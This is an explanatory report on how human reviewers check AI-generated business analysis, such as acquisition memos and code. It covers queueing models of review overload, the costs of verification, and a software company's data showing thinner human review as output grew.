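# Human review of AI-generated analysis before business decisions

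## How AI analysis reaches an executive and what the reviewer does

In human review of AI-generated analysis, a person checks a market study, forecast, financial model, contract or piece of code that someone has produced with an AI system before anyone relies on it. The process has changed little from how companies checked junior staff's work before AI. Someone prepares the work, a more senior person checks and signs it, and an executive acts on it. But preparation is now much faster, so a team can produce more analysis than its senior staff have time to check. Whether reviewers can keep pace, how far a company should hold them answerable for what they miss, and what evidence would justify relying on the work they approve are open questions.

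In this report, *review* means a person's check of an AI output before anyone relies on it. *Verification* is the narrower task of testing a claim, figure or step against a source or an independent calculation. A manager who reads a whole memo and finds it plausible has reviewed it but may not have verified any of it. *Sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval of an output for use, and a sign-off that leaves no comment or other trace of checking is a *silent approval*. An *escaped error* is an error that passes review and reaches the decision. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. Legal liability is narrower because it is the duty to bear a loss or penalty. A manager can be accountable to her employer for a bad memo without owing anyone damages.

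### From request to decision

In an invented example, a manufacturer of cold-storage equipment is considering whether to buy a smaller European firm that makes temperature sensors. The owners want €110 million. The head of corporate development asks a junior team for an acquisition memo with a market forecast and a valuation model. This step starts with a question, a price, a deadline and access to the data room, the store of confidential accounts and contracts that a seller opens to a bidder. It produces a brief of perhaps half a page. The brief determines much of the analysis before anyone has opened a source, because the team will answer the question it contains, which is whether the target is worth €110 million.

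Two analysts then give the brief, the target's accounts and some market reports to an AI tool, which may also search the web. This is an ordinary use of AI. Strategy teams get the most from AI in sizing markets, analysing competitors and estimating the value of different moves across scenarios, according to *How AI is transforming strategy development*, an article by the management consultancy McKinsey. This step produces a twenty-page memo, a forecast and a spreadsheet. The sources are easiest to consult at this stage, but the analysts may open every market report or read only the tool's summaries.

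Reviewers' experience also matters. McKinsey Quarterly cites Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, two senior engineering leaders at Microsoft, who argue that AI coding assistants speed up senior engineers but hold back early-career developers, who lack the judgement to steer and verify the output. Their opinion is about programmers, but it plausibly extends to junior analysts, who must also find faults in fluent work in a field they are still learning. The argument is not supported by measurements of either group.

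The valuation in the spreadsheet rests on a standard formula. In its simplest form, the value of a business is next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate (the yearly return that a buyer demands for the risk) and the rate at which the cash flow will grow for good. The analysts expect €8 million next year, use a discount rate of 10 per cent and take long-run growth of 3 per cent from the market forecast. Eight divided by 0.07 gives about €114 million, slightly more than the asking price, and they recommend the purchase. (A working model would normally forecast several years one by one and apply the formula only to the years after that.)

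The manager receives the memo, the spreadsheet and a list of references. She may not receive the instructions the analysts gave the tool, the scenarios they dropped or the passages the tool used. She can open the sources if the analysts attached them, and she can enter the data room, but each visit takes time. She sends back corrections and questions, and the analysts revise.

The reviewer then signs off on the corrected memo by adding her name and the date. Unless the company asks for more, the record will not show which figures she recalculated or whether she opened any of the references.

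The executive committee gets a two-page summary with the memo attached. Its members see the recommendation, the figure of €114 million and a chart of the forecast. They could ask for the spreadsheet, but with six other items on the agenda they probably will not. The people with the most authority over the purchase are therefore the least likely to check the sources, and they rely on the manager's sign-off instead.

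### What there is to check

"Please review this" can mean at least five different jobs, and they call for different skills.

Checking facts and citations is the most straightforward of them. The analysts cite a trade association's report for the 3 per cent growth, and the manager can find out in a few minutes whether the report exists and contains the figure. Suppose it does, but 3 per cent is the worldwide rate, and the same page gives 2 per cent for Europe, where the target makes nearly all its sales. At 2 per cent the formula gives €100 million, and the purchase no longer makes sense at the asking price. Looking up the source is enough to catch this error, provided the manager checks whether it supports the analysts' use of the figure and not only whether the number is on the page.

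Calculations also have right answers, but she has to redo them rather than look them up. If a sum in the spreadsheet skips a row containing €0.5 million a year in warranty costs, the true cash flow is €7.5 million and the value is about €107 million, again below the price. She can find the error without knowing the sensor business, but she needs a spreadsheet with live formulas, because a table of pasted results doesn't show which rows were added up.

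The manager can only partly check assumptions by looking things up. She can narrow the range by finding the discount rates her company used in earlier deals and the target's sales growth over the past decade. But she cannot look up growth over the next twenty years, and competent people differ on whether 10 per cent is enough reward for this firm's risk. A colleague who preferred 11 per cent would arrive at €100 million without anyone having made a mistake.

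Omissions pose a different problem because the reviewer has no sentence to check. Suppose one customer accounts for a third of the target's sales and its contract runs out next spring. The analysts did not ask about customers, so the memo doesn't mention them. The manager will notice the gap only if she knows from experience what an acquisition memo should cover. Once she suspects it, she can confirm it with ten minutes in the data room.

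Finally, the memo may address the wrong question. It covers whether the target is worth €110 million, but the committee may need to know whether the company should own a sensor maker at all, when it could license the technology or develop its own. Every figure in the memo could be correct and the committee could still make a poor decision based on it. No source can settle this, and only someone who knows what the company is trying to achieve can raise the question. Business leaders appear to agree that framing the question matters. In BCG's *When Everyone Uses AI Companies Risk Critical Skills* (2026), they rated understanding and framing the problem as the skill most critical to an organisation's performance, and judgement and decision-making as the skill that AI puts most at risk. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how often memos address the wrong question, and BCG, as a consultancy,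 has an interest in companies worrying about this.

A careful person who knows little about the business can check citations and formulas, but judging assumptions, omissions and framing requires someone senior, whose time is scarce. AI drafting adds to the senior reviewer's work because producing another scenario takes almost no effort. If each scenario has its own growth rate, discount rate and profit margin, a manager reviewing a memo with five scenarios has to judge fifteen values, compared with three for a single scenario.

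### Why the question is pressing now

In its 2026 survey on human capital trends, Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, found that 60 per cent of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. Deloitte worked with Oxford Economics to survey more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries, and added separate surveys of workers, managers and executives. The firm sells advice on how to organise such decisions, so it gains if the practice looks widespread and badly governed. The figure is also an imprecise estimate of how many executives act on AI-written analysis such as the acquisition memo. It could be too high, because "regularly use" could cover a chatbot's summary of a long document as well as a valuation. It could also be too low, because it leaves out executives who never open an AI tool but vote on memos that junior teams drafted with one.

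*The judgment bottleneck: Balancing AI and human speeds in strategy*, which McKinsey published in October 2026, is about the mismatch between the speed of AI drafting and the speed of human checking. The Indian news agency ANI covered it on 21 October and cited a strategy team that had cut five weeks of financial analysis to less than two days. On 9 November, ANI described a junior team that used AI to produce its outputs 10 to 20 times faster and to evaluate three to five times as many scenarios for a strategic decision. The executives above that team needed more time to review the results because they could not tell which assumptions and data the results were based on.

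*La IA corre, el juicio camina*, a column in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, attributes the examples in both agency reports to the same October report, so they amount to one piece of evidence. The column also describes an executive from that report who used to brief his strategy team on a Monday and have a week before the team needed him again. Now the team returns within hours with finished work, and he admits that he doesn't have the capacity to review it all.

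These are anecdotes about companies that the press accounts don't name, and the five-week figure is an executive's own description of his team. Nothing connects that team with the junior team whose executives slowed down, so the two accounts don't show that a company saved five weeks and then lost them in review. The accounts also differ on what slowed down. In ANI's version the executives needed longer to review, while in La Nación's they took longer to decide. The second claim is stronger, because a team that goes from 25 working days to two has saved 23, and review would have to grow by more than that before the decision came later than it used to. McKinsey's wording, as ANI quotes it, is only that leaders "may even make decisions more slowly". The press accounts don't report how much longer the executives took or whether they decided better or worse.

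Longer review is not obviously a bad sign. A manager who knows her analysts can ask how they arrived at a figure such as 3 per cent and judge the answer partly by who gives it. If they cannot explain the figure because a tool supplied it, she has to spend time tracing it instead of having a short conversation. That is a real drawback of AI drafting, but some of the extra time may be scrutiny that the old memos deserved and never got. Complaints about too much material also predate the current tools. In a 2023 study by the software company Oracle, cited by Deloitte, 72 per cent of business leaders said that the volume of data and their distrust of it had at some point stopped them from making any decision.

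McKinsey has a financial stake in the diagnosis. It advertises help with strategic decisions, mergers and corporate finance on its website, and about 40 per cent of its revenue comes from advising on AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism's *Consult and Sulk* relayed. It earns money when clients adopt AI and again when they seek help with the consequences. The anecdotes may still be true, and they are consistent with how a backlog grows whenever work arrives faster than people can clear it, but they can't show how common the problem is.

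McKinsey advises companies to expand their capacity for human judgement, chiefly by protecting senior people's attention. La Nación describes this as sorting decisions by type. Software handles routine decisions, such as dynamic pricing, under clear rules. People lead uncertain ones, such as entering a market, with support from AI, and the person accountable for a merger decides on it. Deloitte proposes a similar sorting, using Amazon's distinction between "one-way doors", which are decisions that are hard to reverse, and "two-way doors", which a company can decide quickly because it can undo them. Under Deloitte's proposal, executives would also see the key assumptions and what they "would have to believe" instead of a full report. For the sensor maker, this would be a single line stating that, at €110 million, the committee has to believe the target's cash flow will grow by at least 2.7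 per cent a year indefinitely.

McKinsey also wants companies to train people to assess and verify AI-generated analysis. One company in the report requires its tool to show the formulas, data and assumptions at every step, and the team to be able to answer questions about them. These requirements would have exposed the missing warranty row and perhaps the worldwide growth rate, but they would have helped less with the customer contract that no one thought to ask about.

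This advice is in some tension with another McKinsey suggestion, that faster analysis could let companies revisit how they allocate resources every quarter or month instead of once a year. Monthly reviews would give executives twelve sets of analysis to judge each year instead of one. In a separate report, described in The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, the firm argues that speed in one place is not enough. It recalls that many factories first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same layout, and that the breakthrough came only when they rearranged the machines around the work. A company that speeds up its analysts without changing how the manager and the committee work is arguably at the same early stage.

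McKinsey's remaining recommendation is to maintain accountability by naming an owner for every important decision. It warns that companies may run AI-generated analysis through further AI models, producing more analysis that people understand less. Deloitte's list of difficulties with using AI in decisions includes unclear chains of responsibility and people feeling less ownership of decisions that AI has made. Naming an owner makes clear whom to ask when the acquisition goes wrong, but it does not by itself give the manager the time, live spreadsheet or source documents she would have needed to find the error.

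## Why checking falls behind when analysis is produced faster

If the manager in the sensor example reviews full time, she has 40 hours a week for it. Six memos arrive each week and each takes her four hours to check, so she needs 24 hours. Her *utilisation*, the reviewing hours demanded divided by the reviewing hours available, is 0.6. The 16 spare hours are enough for a difficult memo or two days of illness.

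The analysts then begin drafting with AI and send her 18 memos a week. At four hours each, these take 72 hours to check, so utilisation is 1.8. She finishes ten memos a week and the backlog grows by eight. After 13 weeks, 104 memos are waiting, and a new one has more than ten weeks of work ahead of it. The backlog will keep growing unless she gets each check below about 2.2 hours (40 hours divided by 18 memos). Longer memos would have the same effect. If the analysts still sent six a week but added so many scenarios that each took 12 hours to check, utilisation would also be 1.8.

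The same calculation appears in papers on other kinds of review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats review as accountable only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, does not exceed the time reviewers have. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies a similar ratio to scientific publishing and assumes that checking becomes selective once the ratio exceeds one.

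When AI produces memos faster than a manager can check them, the company can let memos wait or check each one less. It will probably check them less, because the executive committee expects the memos by a fixed meeting date. The committee would notice late memos, but it is unlikely to notice that the manager spent two hours on each one instead of four.

### What shorter checks let through

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, built a mathematical model of this kind of work. They describe the chance that a draft still contains an undetected error after r hours of review as

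p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−kr)

Here p₀ is the base rate of error, the share of drafts that are flawed before anyone checks them, and p∞ is the share that stays flawed however long the reviewer looks. The constant k measures how quickly she finds errors. The factor e^(−kr) falls from one towards zero as she spends more time, so she finds more errors in the early hours of a check than in the later ones.

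The following values are invented. Suppose 30 per cent of the memos arrive with a serious flaw, 3 per cent have one that no amount of reading will reveal, and k is 0.5 per hour, so the manager finds about 39 per cent of the remaining findable flaws in each hour of reading. She corrects what she finds and approves the memo.

| Memos arriving a week | Hours on each | Utilisation | Approved memos still flawed | Flawed memos approved a week |
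|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 6.7% | 0.4 |
| 18 (10 finished) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 6.7% | 0.7, and the backlog grows by 8 |
| 18 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 11.9% | 2.1 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 16.9% | 3.0 |

When the number of memos triples and the manager cuts her checks to 2.2 hours each, the number of flawed memos she approves rises about fivefold, from 0.4 to 2.1 a week. The extra volume alone would have raised it to 1.2, and the shorter checks account for the rest. To regain her old slack, she would have to limit each check to 80 minutes, and she would then approve three flawed memos a week.

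Shorter checks are still a sensible response to the overload if all the memos look equally risky, because the first hour of a check lowers the chance of a remaining flaw by almost 11 percentage points and the fourth hour by little more than two. If she spent the full four hours on each of ten memos and approved the other eight unread, about 3.1 flawed memos would get through each week, compared with 2.1 if she spread her time evenly across all 18.

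### How the queue can lengthen when the average task gets shorter

Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on waiting. They count the human time an AI-assisted task takes as review plus rework, where rework is the time people later spend correcting an error that review missed. Most tasks need only review, but a few also need rework and take much longer.

The average time a task waits before anyone starts on it follows from a standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

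average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

The first factor measures congestion and depends on utilisation, ρ. The factor is 1.5 when ρ is 0.6, 9 when ρ is 0.9 and 99 when ρ is 0.99. When ρ is one or more, the queue has no stable length. The second factor measures how unpredictable the tasks are. If every task takes the same time, c² is zero and the factor is one half. If a few tasks take far longer than the rest, c² is large and the average wait grows, because everything that arrives during a long task has to wait behind it. The last factor is the average human time per task, m, divided by the rate C at which the team can supply it.

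For the manager's original six memos, if each takes exactly four hours, the formula gives an average wait of three working hours. With 18 memos and two-hour checks, utilisation is 0.9 and the wait is nine hours, even though each check takes half as long. Because she is then near full capacity, spending just six more minutes on each memo would double the wait to 18 hours.

The formula also shows how AI can reduce the average time per task yet make people wait longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a task done by hand takes one hour on average and rarely much more or less. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and 15 per cent of the drafts come back for rework. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the times vary far more (c² is 1.25 instead of 0.10). If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and about 42 minutes with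 AI. The waits are equal when about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour. At 0.9 tasks an hour, a team working by hand is near its limit, and AI shortens the wait from almost five hours to a little over three.

In this illustration, AI lengthens the queue of a team that has time to spare and shortens the queue of a team that is nearly full. In the complaint McKinsey reported, executives with a great deal to review fell behind, but McKinsey's junior team was producing far more than before, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo compare the two ways of working at the same rate of arrivals. If AI doubles arrivals from one task every two hours to one every hour, their formula gives an average wait of almost five and a half hours, up from 33 minutes. The extra volume therefore probably matters more in the business anecdotes than the unevenness behind their paper's main result.

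### Which drafts a busy reviewer skips

A reviewer can give some drafts more attention than others. A vague citation or a missing calculation suggests errors, while a routine request from a careful analyst looks safe. Bartolucci and Vivo's second result is about how a rational reviewer uses such signs when time is short.

She weighs the cost of her time against the loss she expects to prevent. Let θ be the cost of an hour of her time, including the cost of delaying everything else in the queue, and let K be the loss if an error goes undetected. Checking is worth starting only if the chance that the draft is flawed exceeds θ/(kK). She approves drafts below that threshold without checking them, and spends longer on those above it the more likely they look to be flawed.

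Suppose an undetected error in a routine comparison of suppliers would cost the company €4,000. In a quiet week, an hour of the manager's time costs €100, and with k at 0.5 the threshold is 5 per cent. She spends about 2.2 hours checking a draft that she thinks has a 15 per cent chance of being flawed. In a busy week, each hour she spends holds up other work and costs €400, so the threshold rises to 20 per cent and she doesn't check the same draft at all. She still checks a draft with a 30 per cent chance of a flaw, but for about 50 minutes instead of 3.6 hours.

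The threshold can rise just when the drafts get worse. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked cases, tasks arrive at the same rate but more of them look risky. The reviewer spends longer on those, the queue grows, and time spent on one task holds up more of the others, so the threshold climbs from about 11 to 33 per cent. Quarter-end reporting could plausibly work like this, since unusual items tend to arrive when everyone is busiest. On this account, a reviewer may approve drafts unread because of the queue, not because she is lazy or too trusting, and telling her to be more careful would not shorten it.

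But the result depends heavily on K. If the sensor memo leads the company to overpay by €10 million, the threshold is a tiny fraction of one per cent even in the busy week. By the formula, a memo with a 30 per cent chance of such a flaw warrants about 19 hours of checking when the manager is free and about 16 when she is busy. The model therefore gives a good reason to skim a supplier comparison but almost none to skim an acquisition memo. A reviewer who skims the acquisition memo anyway has probably underestimated the risk or is weighing a different loss from the company's, such as her own embarrassment.

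Some evidence suggests that people check less when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average. A promotion changes more than the hours, but one would expect a more experienced examiner to do better, so lack of time is a plausible explanation. Examining patents is closer to a manager's review of a memo than testing code is, because examiners also read documents and judge them against outside sources. However, they do not usually know how much harm a mistake will do, so the research supports the general effect of time pressure but not the threshold formula.

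In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested a related prediction by having one AI model check AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched abruptly from checking almost nothing to checking everything. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Lijo had written the costs of checking and of errors into the reviewer's instructions, and he cautions that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

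### When AI relieves an overloaded team

Bartolucci and Vivo's third result applies to a team that already has more work than it can do by hand. However fast AI produces drafts, it can make the team's workload manageable only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task manually.

The team must also use AI on enough of its work to keep up. Suppose a task takes one hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, and 1.1 tasks arrive every hour. The team falls steadily behind if it does every task by hand, but it can keep up if it uses AI for at least 61 per cent of them. At 1.2 tasks an hour, it cannot keep up even if it uses AI for everything.

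Rework also reduces the number of memos the manager can handle. Checking 18 memos for 2.2 hours each fills her week and leaves no time to correct the errors she misses. About 12 per cent of the memos she approves are flawed. If each missed error later takes her 20 hours to correct, expected rework adds 2.4 hours per memo, so each memo needs 4.6 hours in total and 18 need 83 hours. Changing the length of her checks wouldn't solve this, because shorter checks add rework about as fast as they save review time, and longer ones use up the hours directly. On these figures, the total never falls much below 4.6 hours a memo, so she can handle eight or nine memos a week.

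If someone else has to deal with the errors, the reviewer's timesheet will still show a manageable week. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when a company leaves out the work that its errors create for customers, auditors or later reporting periods. This is especially likely with strategic decisions. An overvalued acquisition may not be written down in the accounts until years later, and by then nobody will attribute the hours spent dealing with it to the person who reviewed the memo.

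All three results are theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism. They acknowledge that the variability of AI-assisted work is the hardest parameter to estimate, because it depends on rare and expensive failures. To estimate it, a company would have to track each task long enough to see whether it came back for rework, and the review loads measured so far are mostly from software companies. The model also assumes that longer checks make errors rarer but don't make the remaining ones less serious. If reviewers tend to find the worst errors first, rework will be milder than the model predicts. The main calculations assume that tasks arrive at random, but board papers arrive in clusters before meetings, which would make the waits longer.

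The assumption that fits the acquisition memo least well is that one pooled team does all the work, so that time AI saves on drafting is available for checking. In the sensor example, the analysts save the time but the extra memos go to the manager, who can use that time only if the analysts are competent to review. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest treating the team's capacity as that of the scarce senior reviewers, and they name a model with separate junior and senior stages as one of the most important extensions. Such a model would probably make the manager's position look worse, because AI can reduce the junior stage's work while adding to the senior stage's.

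### Whether checking will get cheaper too

Waiting a year or two for checking to become as cheap as drafting may not clear the bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the gap between the two costs will widen unless companies and governments invest heavily in closing it. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. Doubling computing power therefore halves the cost of automating the task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the result.

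A company will hand a task to AI when that is cheaper than paying a person. It will check the result only if checking costs less than the company is willing to spend. As automation gets cheaper, more tasks meet the first condition but not the second, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to deploy the work unchecked. The company gets the savings immediately, while much of the eventual loss may fall on others. In their model, a company's spending on checking falls towards the minimum as its liability for failures approaches zero.

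This incentive is clearest in work that a company sells. A software supplier that ships faulty code can leave part of the damage with its customers, but a company that overpays to acquire a sensor maker bears the loss itself. A milder version of the problem may still exist inside the company, because the analysts get credit for a fast memo this quarter and the loss appears after some of them have changed jobs. Catalini and colleagues do not measure how often either happens.

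Their cost of verification also covers more than checking a memo. They multiply by the time until the outcome is known because they count the whole period during which someone is answerable for an undetected error. By that measure, a ten-year investment has an extremely high cost of verification, however good the tools are. The formula suits the manager's judgement of the discount rate much better than her check of a citation, because she can look up the source of a growth rate without waiting ten years to see how the sensor market turns out.

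Checking can also get faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a study in which people checked court files against a list of legal requirements. The files came from cases that the creditor wins because the defendant has not responded. With an AI assistant, reviewers spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6 per cent. The accuracy result matters because a tool could also save time simply by encouraging people to accept its answers.

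If the manager saved the same 25 per cent, each memo would take three hours and she could check 13 a week instead of ten, but 18 memos would still need 54 hours. To keep up, she would have to cut her checking time per memo by about 45 per cent. Her actual saving would probably be smaller than the study's, because comparing a court file with a fixed list is more like checking citations than judging whether a company should own a sensor maker.

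*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also compared ways of helping people judge AI answers. Some participants had only the source document, and others had automated tools that supplied supporting information. The groups took different amounts of time, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. So how a company presents the evidence can affect how long a check takes even when it doesn't make people more accurate.

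Software can do some of the checking itself. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating false news articles with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an article cost 1.4 US cents to write and 18 cents to check, or 13 times as much. For the cheapest models, the ratio was above 100. These ratios seem to support Catalini and colleagues, but the absolute cost matters more to a company, and 20 cents is trivial compared with the cost of an hour of a senior manager's time. If the agent's checks were reliable, the company could run them on every memo. The cost figures don't measure that reliability, and public news claims are easier to look up than a target's confidential accounts.

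*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that this approach is limited because checkers that are accurate, take little effort to run and cannot be fooled by a system that learns exist only where formal rules settle the answer, as in mathematical proofs, running programs and games. A spreadsheet's arithmetic comes close to meeting that standard, but no comparable checker exists for the claim that customers will still want the target's sensors in ten years.

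Better drafts would also help, though perhaps less than expected. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate stops checking once the remaining risk no longer justifies her time. If the AI improves, she reaches that point sooner and saves time, but about as many errors escape as before, until the AI is so reliable that she can stop checking altogether. Making each check quicker does reduce escaped errors, because further checking becomes worthwhile. Lijo also calculates a limit on the speed gain from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. With GPT-5, a 2025 model, review time alone limits work to 3.6 times its unaided speed, even if every draft is perfect.

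Later reviewers may save time too. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author organises an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. An analyst who spends half an hour linking figures to their sources could save time for the manager, the finance director and any committee member who checks them. Catalini and colleagues' basic formula, which treats the cost of verification as fixed, therefore looks too pessimistic. They themselves expect the cost to fall as tools make AI's work easier to inspect, and their forecast of a widening gap depends on those tools not improving fast enough.

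Whether faster tools let the manager keep up depends on how her four hours per memo divide between looking things up and exercising judgement. If she spends 2.5 hours on sources and calculations and 1.5 on assumptions, omissions and the question itself, tools that cut the first part to half an hour reduce each memo to two hours. She can then review 18 memos in 36 hours, which fits into her week. If judgement takes 2.5 hours instead, 18 memos take 45 hours even when checking sources and calculations takes no time.

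## What companies did when output outgrew review

The most detailed measurements of reviewers in the manager's position come from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the company's shared code. A colleague normally reads it, may comment on it and approves it, much as the manager does with a memo. The developers submitted 196,212 pull requests over the period.

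He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly submissions before and after that developer started using AI, then compared the change with that of coworkers over the same months. Usage logs from two coding tools showed roughly when each developer started. Because developers started in different months, this method could separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that year, including pressure from management, which a simple comparison of the company before and after June 2025 could not do. It isolates the effect only if the adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their coworkers'. The adopters' output was flat before they started, which supports that assumption, but some may have decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI.

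The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer made 44.3 submissions, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. Other methods give smaller and less certain estimates. The median submission grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

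### How the company kept up

By April 2026 the company's developers were making 3.1 times as many submissions as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Since the submissions were also longer, each reviewer probably had more than twice as much to read.

The company relied mainly on software to help review keep up with output. The share of submissions that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received written comments from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all submissions, so their number rose substantially as the total grew. The table converts the shares into numbers, assuming they start from the same early-2025 baseline as the volume.

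| What human reviewers did | Early 2025, per 100 submissions | April 2026, per 310 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | about 145 |
| Did not review | 11 | about 100 |

The number of submissions that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three submissions a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

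A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. An experienced developer can read 60 lines carefully, find nothing wrong and approve them without comment, and half of all submissions were already approved without comment before the target existed. Better code might also explain why reviewers commented less, but a shortage of time for close reading is more likely. When He and colleagues compared submissions by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments than the others after adjusting for size. They also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

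The company's overall review times fell in early 2026 because fewer submissions went through careful review, which was still slower than before the surge. The time it took to finish 90% of accepted submissions peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For submissions that received written human comments, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. A company that tracks only how quickly its memos come back could wrongly conclude that review has caught up.

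### Whether the code got worse

If thinner review had let many more faults through, developers would have had to undo or repair more of their work. He et al. looked for such an increase and did not find one. Reverts (submissions that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of all submissions than before, and their share of a developer's own submissions did not rise after the developer adopted AI.

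Follow-up bug fixes were no more worrying. In the week after an AI-written submission, authors were about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after other submissions. They were also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the increase in activity was not specific to bug fixes.

The company stopped having people check nearly a third of its submissions, and the available measures show no sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers or the company's tests may have caught the faults, or many of the human reviews it gave up may not have been catching much. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the last would be uncomfortable for anyone who relies on sign-off as a safeguard.

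The measures could still have missed harm. Developers may have used AI for safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises, and the number matters to a company that loses money on each failure. At April 2026 usage levels, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, and total submissions were 1.8 times as high. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than new features. Without the company's list of reported faults, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

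Measuring reverts and quick fixes also misses outages, faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. When fewer people read the code, some faults may take longer to notice. He et al. therefore interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage.

The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A bank with twenty-year-old systems might get less extra code, so its reviewers' workload would grow less.

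### What code has that a memo lacks

Programmers write automated tests, which an AI coding agent can run before a person sees its work, so a function that returns the wrong total may fail a test within seconds. The manager in the sensor example lacks this help because little in a memo beyond the spreadsheet's arithmetic can be tested this way.

Faults in code also tend to show up once people use it. If a payment page breaks, customers complain the same day, whereas the problem with an overvalued acquisition emerges years later. The committee can't reverse its €110 million purchase of the sensor maker, but programmers can usually undo a mistake. They record their work in small sets of changes called commits, each of which can be reversed, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) explain in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*.

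The fall in written comments applies to office work better than the steady revert rate does. A manager's time is as limited as a developer's, and she can approve a memo without comment just as easily. But the software company could tolerate missing some errors in review because it had other ways to find and reverse them. If the manager misses the wrong growth rate, there may be no other check before the purchase.

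Executives know that acquisitions are hard to undo, so they presumably read acquisition memos more carefully than a developer reads 60 lines of code. The software figures are probably a better guide to routine work, such as monthly forecasts and supplier comparisons, where the volume is high and a single mistake does little harm.

### Much more code, slightly more software

The number of submissions measures activity, but a company ultimately wants working products. He and colleagues had no release records, so they couldn't tell how much of the extra code reached customers. Demirer and colleagues studied this later stage with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store code and collaborate on it. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because some apparent non-users in the same year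 might have been using AI privately.

Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 per cent more commits. They worked on only 50 per cent more projects, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating software as a chain of steps, in which people must add effort at each step before the work can move on. If output from the previous step rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next step rises by a factor of

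[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a step responds to a small increase in material from the previous step. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material makes up for a shortage of human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which is low, so ρ is −3.

If θ were 0.5, an invented value, doubling the number of drafts would raise finished work by 21 per cent, tripling it would raise finished work by 24 per cent, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 per cent. If memos followed the same pattern as code, the sensor company would gain very little from tripling its memos rather than doubling them, unless the manager and the committee could also do more.

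The estimate comes from fitting this model to the shrinking gains, not from observing reviewers. Releases may lag for reasons other than review, since someone has to decide what the product should do, and a team that releases once a month may put more into each version. The GitHub results are therefore stronger evidence that human steps limit output than that review is the step responsible.

New apps became more common in three of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues also caution that software is AI's most advanced application and that their figures may not hold elsewhere. For executive decisions, the distinction between drafts and results is probably the useful part, since a committee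 that receives three times as many memos doesn't necessarily make more or better decisions.

### What office workers report

The evidence on documents is much weaker because it is self-reported. None of the sources below includes counts of approvals or comments, so they can't show whether managers have begun to approve memos without commenting.

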